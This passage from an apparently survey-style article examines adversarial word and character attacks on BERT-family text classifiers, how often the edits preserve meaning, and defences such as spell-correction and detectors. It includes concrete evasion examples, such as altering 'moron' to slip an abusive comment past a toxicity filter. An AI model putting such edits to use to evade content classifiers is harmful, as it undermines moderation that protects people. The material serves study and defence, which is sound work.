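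Most of TextFooler's successes therefore depended on words that were not close synonyms. Some of those edits may still have preserved the correct label, because a replacement can shift the meaning of a review without reversing the opinion. A fixed threshold will also reject some good substitutes. A few valid attacks passed the strict checks. In one, BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as Negative, but switched to Positive when "film" became "films".

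The low rates in the table apply only to synonym replacement. Published success rates are hard to compare because attacks use different constraints. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search found more adversarial texts than TextFooler's. TextFooler had appeared stronger because its constraints were looser.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sentiment attacks. Their crowd workers read texts altered by TextFooler, HotFlip's word replacements and the embedding attack that changes one word at a time. For 50 texts from each attack at each of two strengths, the workers judged whether the text was a good paraphrase, how natural it sounded and what sentiment it expressed. On short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. HotFlip's texts were poor paraphrases even though they shared most of their wording with the originals, so a high overlap score does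 not show that the meaning survived.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, and do so more as they grow stronger. But for HotFlip and TextFooler, the workers agreed with the original sentiment more often in the stronger attacks, which doesn't fit this conclusion neatly. With only 50 texts per condition, either this increase or a moderate decrease could be due to chance.

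### What each kind of edit puts at risk

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, collected a larger set of ratings that allows a comparison between character and word changes. They gathered 1.5 million texts that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet, and five crowd workers rated each text in a subset of 5,581. By the workers' median rating, 67.6% of these texts had kept their correct label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments and about half for sentiment.

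Abuse probably survives more often because a comment often contains more than one insult. In one example, an edit to the word "moron" hid a comment from the classifier, but the comment still called its readers fools. The sentiment figure probably overstates how often the edits changed a text's sentiment. For texts labeled positive or negative, a neutral median rating counted as a lost label, and Asthana and colleagues give no ratings of unaltered texts for comparison. Human judges can disagree with the label even on unaltered reviews, as some did in Yuan and colleagues' test of T-PGD.

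For six of the twelve attacks, the table gives the percentage of texts that kept their label. SST-2 contains short phrases from film reviews, and the Wikipedia collection contains abusive comments.

| Attack | What it changes | IMDB | SST-2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 80 | 58 | 84 |
| Pruthi | Characters | 50 | 61 | 78 |
| VIPER | Characters, to similar-looking ones | 35 | 54 | 87 |
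| TextFooler | Words | 41 | 43 | 74 |
| PSO | Words | 49 | 52 | 73 |
| BAE | Words | 45 | 31 | 79 |

Character changes preserved the label more often on SST-2 and Wikipedia, though one Wikipedia comparison was nearly tied. The IMDB results are too mixed to support a general rule. Each figure is based on at most 90 texts (45 for IMDB), so differences of ten points may be due to chance.

The ratings can change the ranking of attacks. On Wikipedia comments, TextFooler fooled the classifiers 82% of the time and DeepWordBug 79%. Multiplying these rates by the share of altered comments rated as keeping their original label gives about 61% for TextFooler and 66% for DeepWordBug. The adjusted gap is too small to establish which attack is better, but the reversal shows that a three-point lead in raw success means little.

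The main risk of changing characters is that readers will notice. They can usually still recover the intended word, unless the misspelling is itself another word, as when Samanta and Mehta's attack turned "winner" into "whiner".

Synonym replacement is harder to notice but can damage the meaning. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler sometimes picked the wrong sense of a word, as in "One man testify the ransom money to the other". It also made grammatical errors, such as replacing "biking" with "motorcycle". Whether a substitute is acceptable can depend on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would not affect the sentiment of a review, but it matters when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid is running" does not imply "a girl is running".

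Fluent replacements can be the most misleading. BAE, which uses BERT to find replacement words, changed "rotten pulp and living worms" to "fresh pulp and living worms". In another review, it changed a viewer from "dissatisfied" with a film to "satisfied". Both altered sentences are grammatical, so a checker that looks only for errors would accept them.

An insertion leaves the original words in place, so the topic usually stays the same. But it can add a falsehood, or reverse a statement with a single "not". Removal adds no odd words for a reader to notice, but it can delete information, break the grammar or reverse the meaning. Jin and colleagues consider both operations unnatural, along with misspelling. The student study mixed insertion, modification and removal, so it can't show which was safest.

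### Checking texts before they reach the classifier

A defender can correct the spelling of every text before classifying it. This should undo a common misspelling such as "flim", and a simple rule can change the numeral 1 inside a word back to the letter l. HotFlip's misspellings are harder to correct because they don't follow common typing errors. One of them, "loral", is one edit away from "local", "moral", "coral", "loyal", "oral" and "floral". The corrector has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them, and a wrong choice can change the meaning.

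A corrector that looks only for unknown words also misses misspellings that are real words. In the abusive comment, TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon", and XLNet's prediction changed from Toxic with 98.3% confidence to Non-toxic with 68.4%. Spelling correction does not help against inserted facts, synonyms or deletions.

Grammar checkers catch some altered texts. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that they can easily detect attacks that introduce errors. In 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, Morris and colleagues' checker found "a" or "an" before a plural 294 times, compared with 20 times in the originals. But it found more errors than in the original for only 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. A defender doesn't have the original for comparison, and an error alone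 doesn't show that a text was altered, because ordinary writers make mistakes too.

Asthana and colleagues trained detectors to recognise altered texts from unusual characters, improbable words and the target classifier's internal activity. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best detector for each collection had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered texts) between 90.5% and 97.3%. The detectors were trained on the same attacks, so these figures may not hold for a new attack or for handmade edits like TextFool's. False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. If a detector correctly classifies 92% of altered texts and 92% of unaltered ones, and one text in 100 is altered, about nine in ten of its alarms will be false.

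Invalid examples can also weaken adversarial training. If a defender adds a review in which "good" has become "bad" and keeps the label Positive, the classifier learns a mistake. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler texts to BERT's training data, its accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell. Adding 825 TFAdjusted texts instead raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%, but they called that experiment preliminary, whereas Morris and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs.
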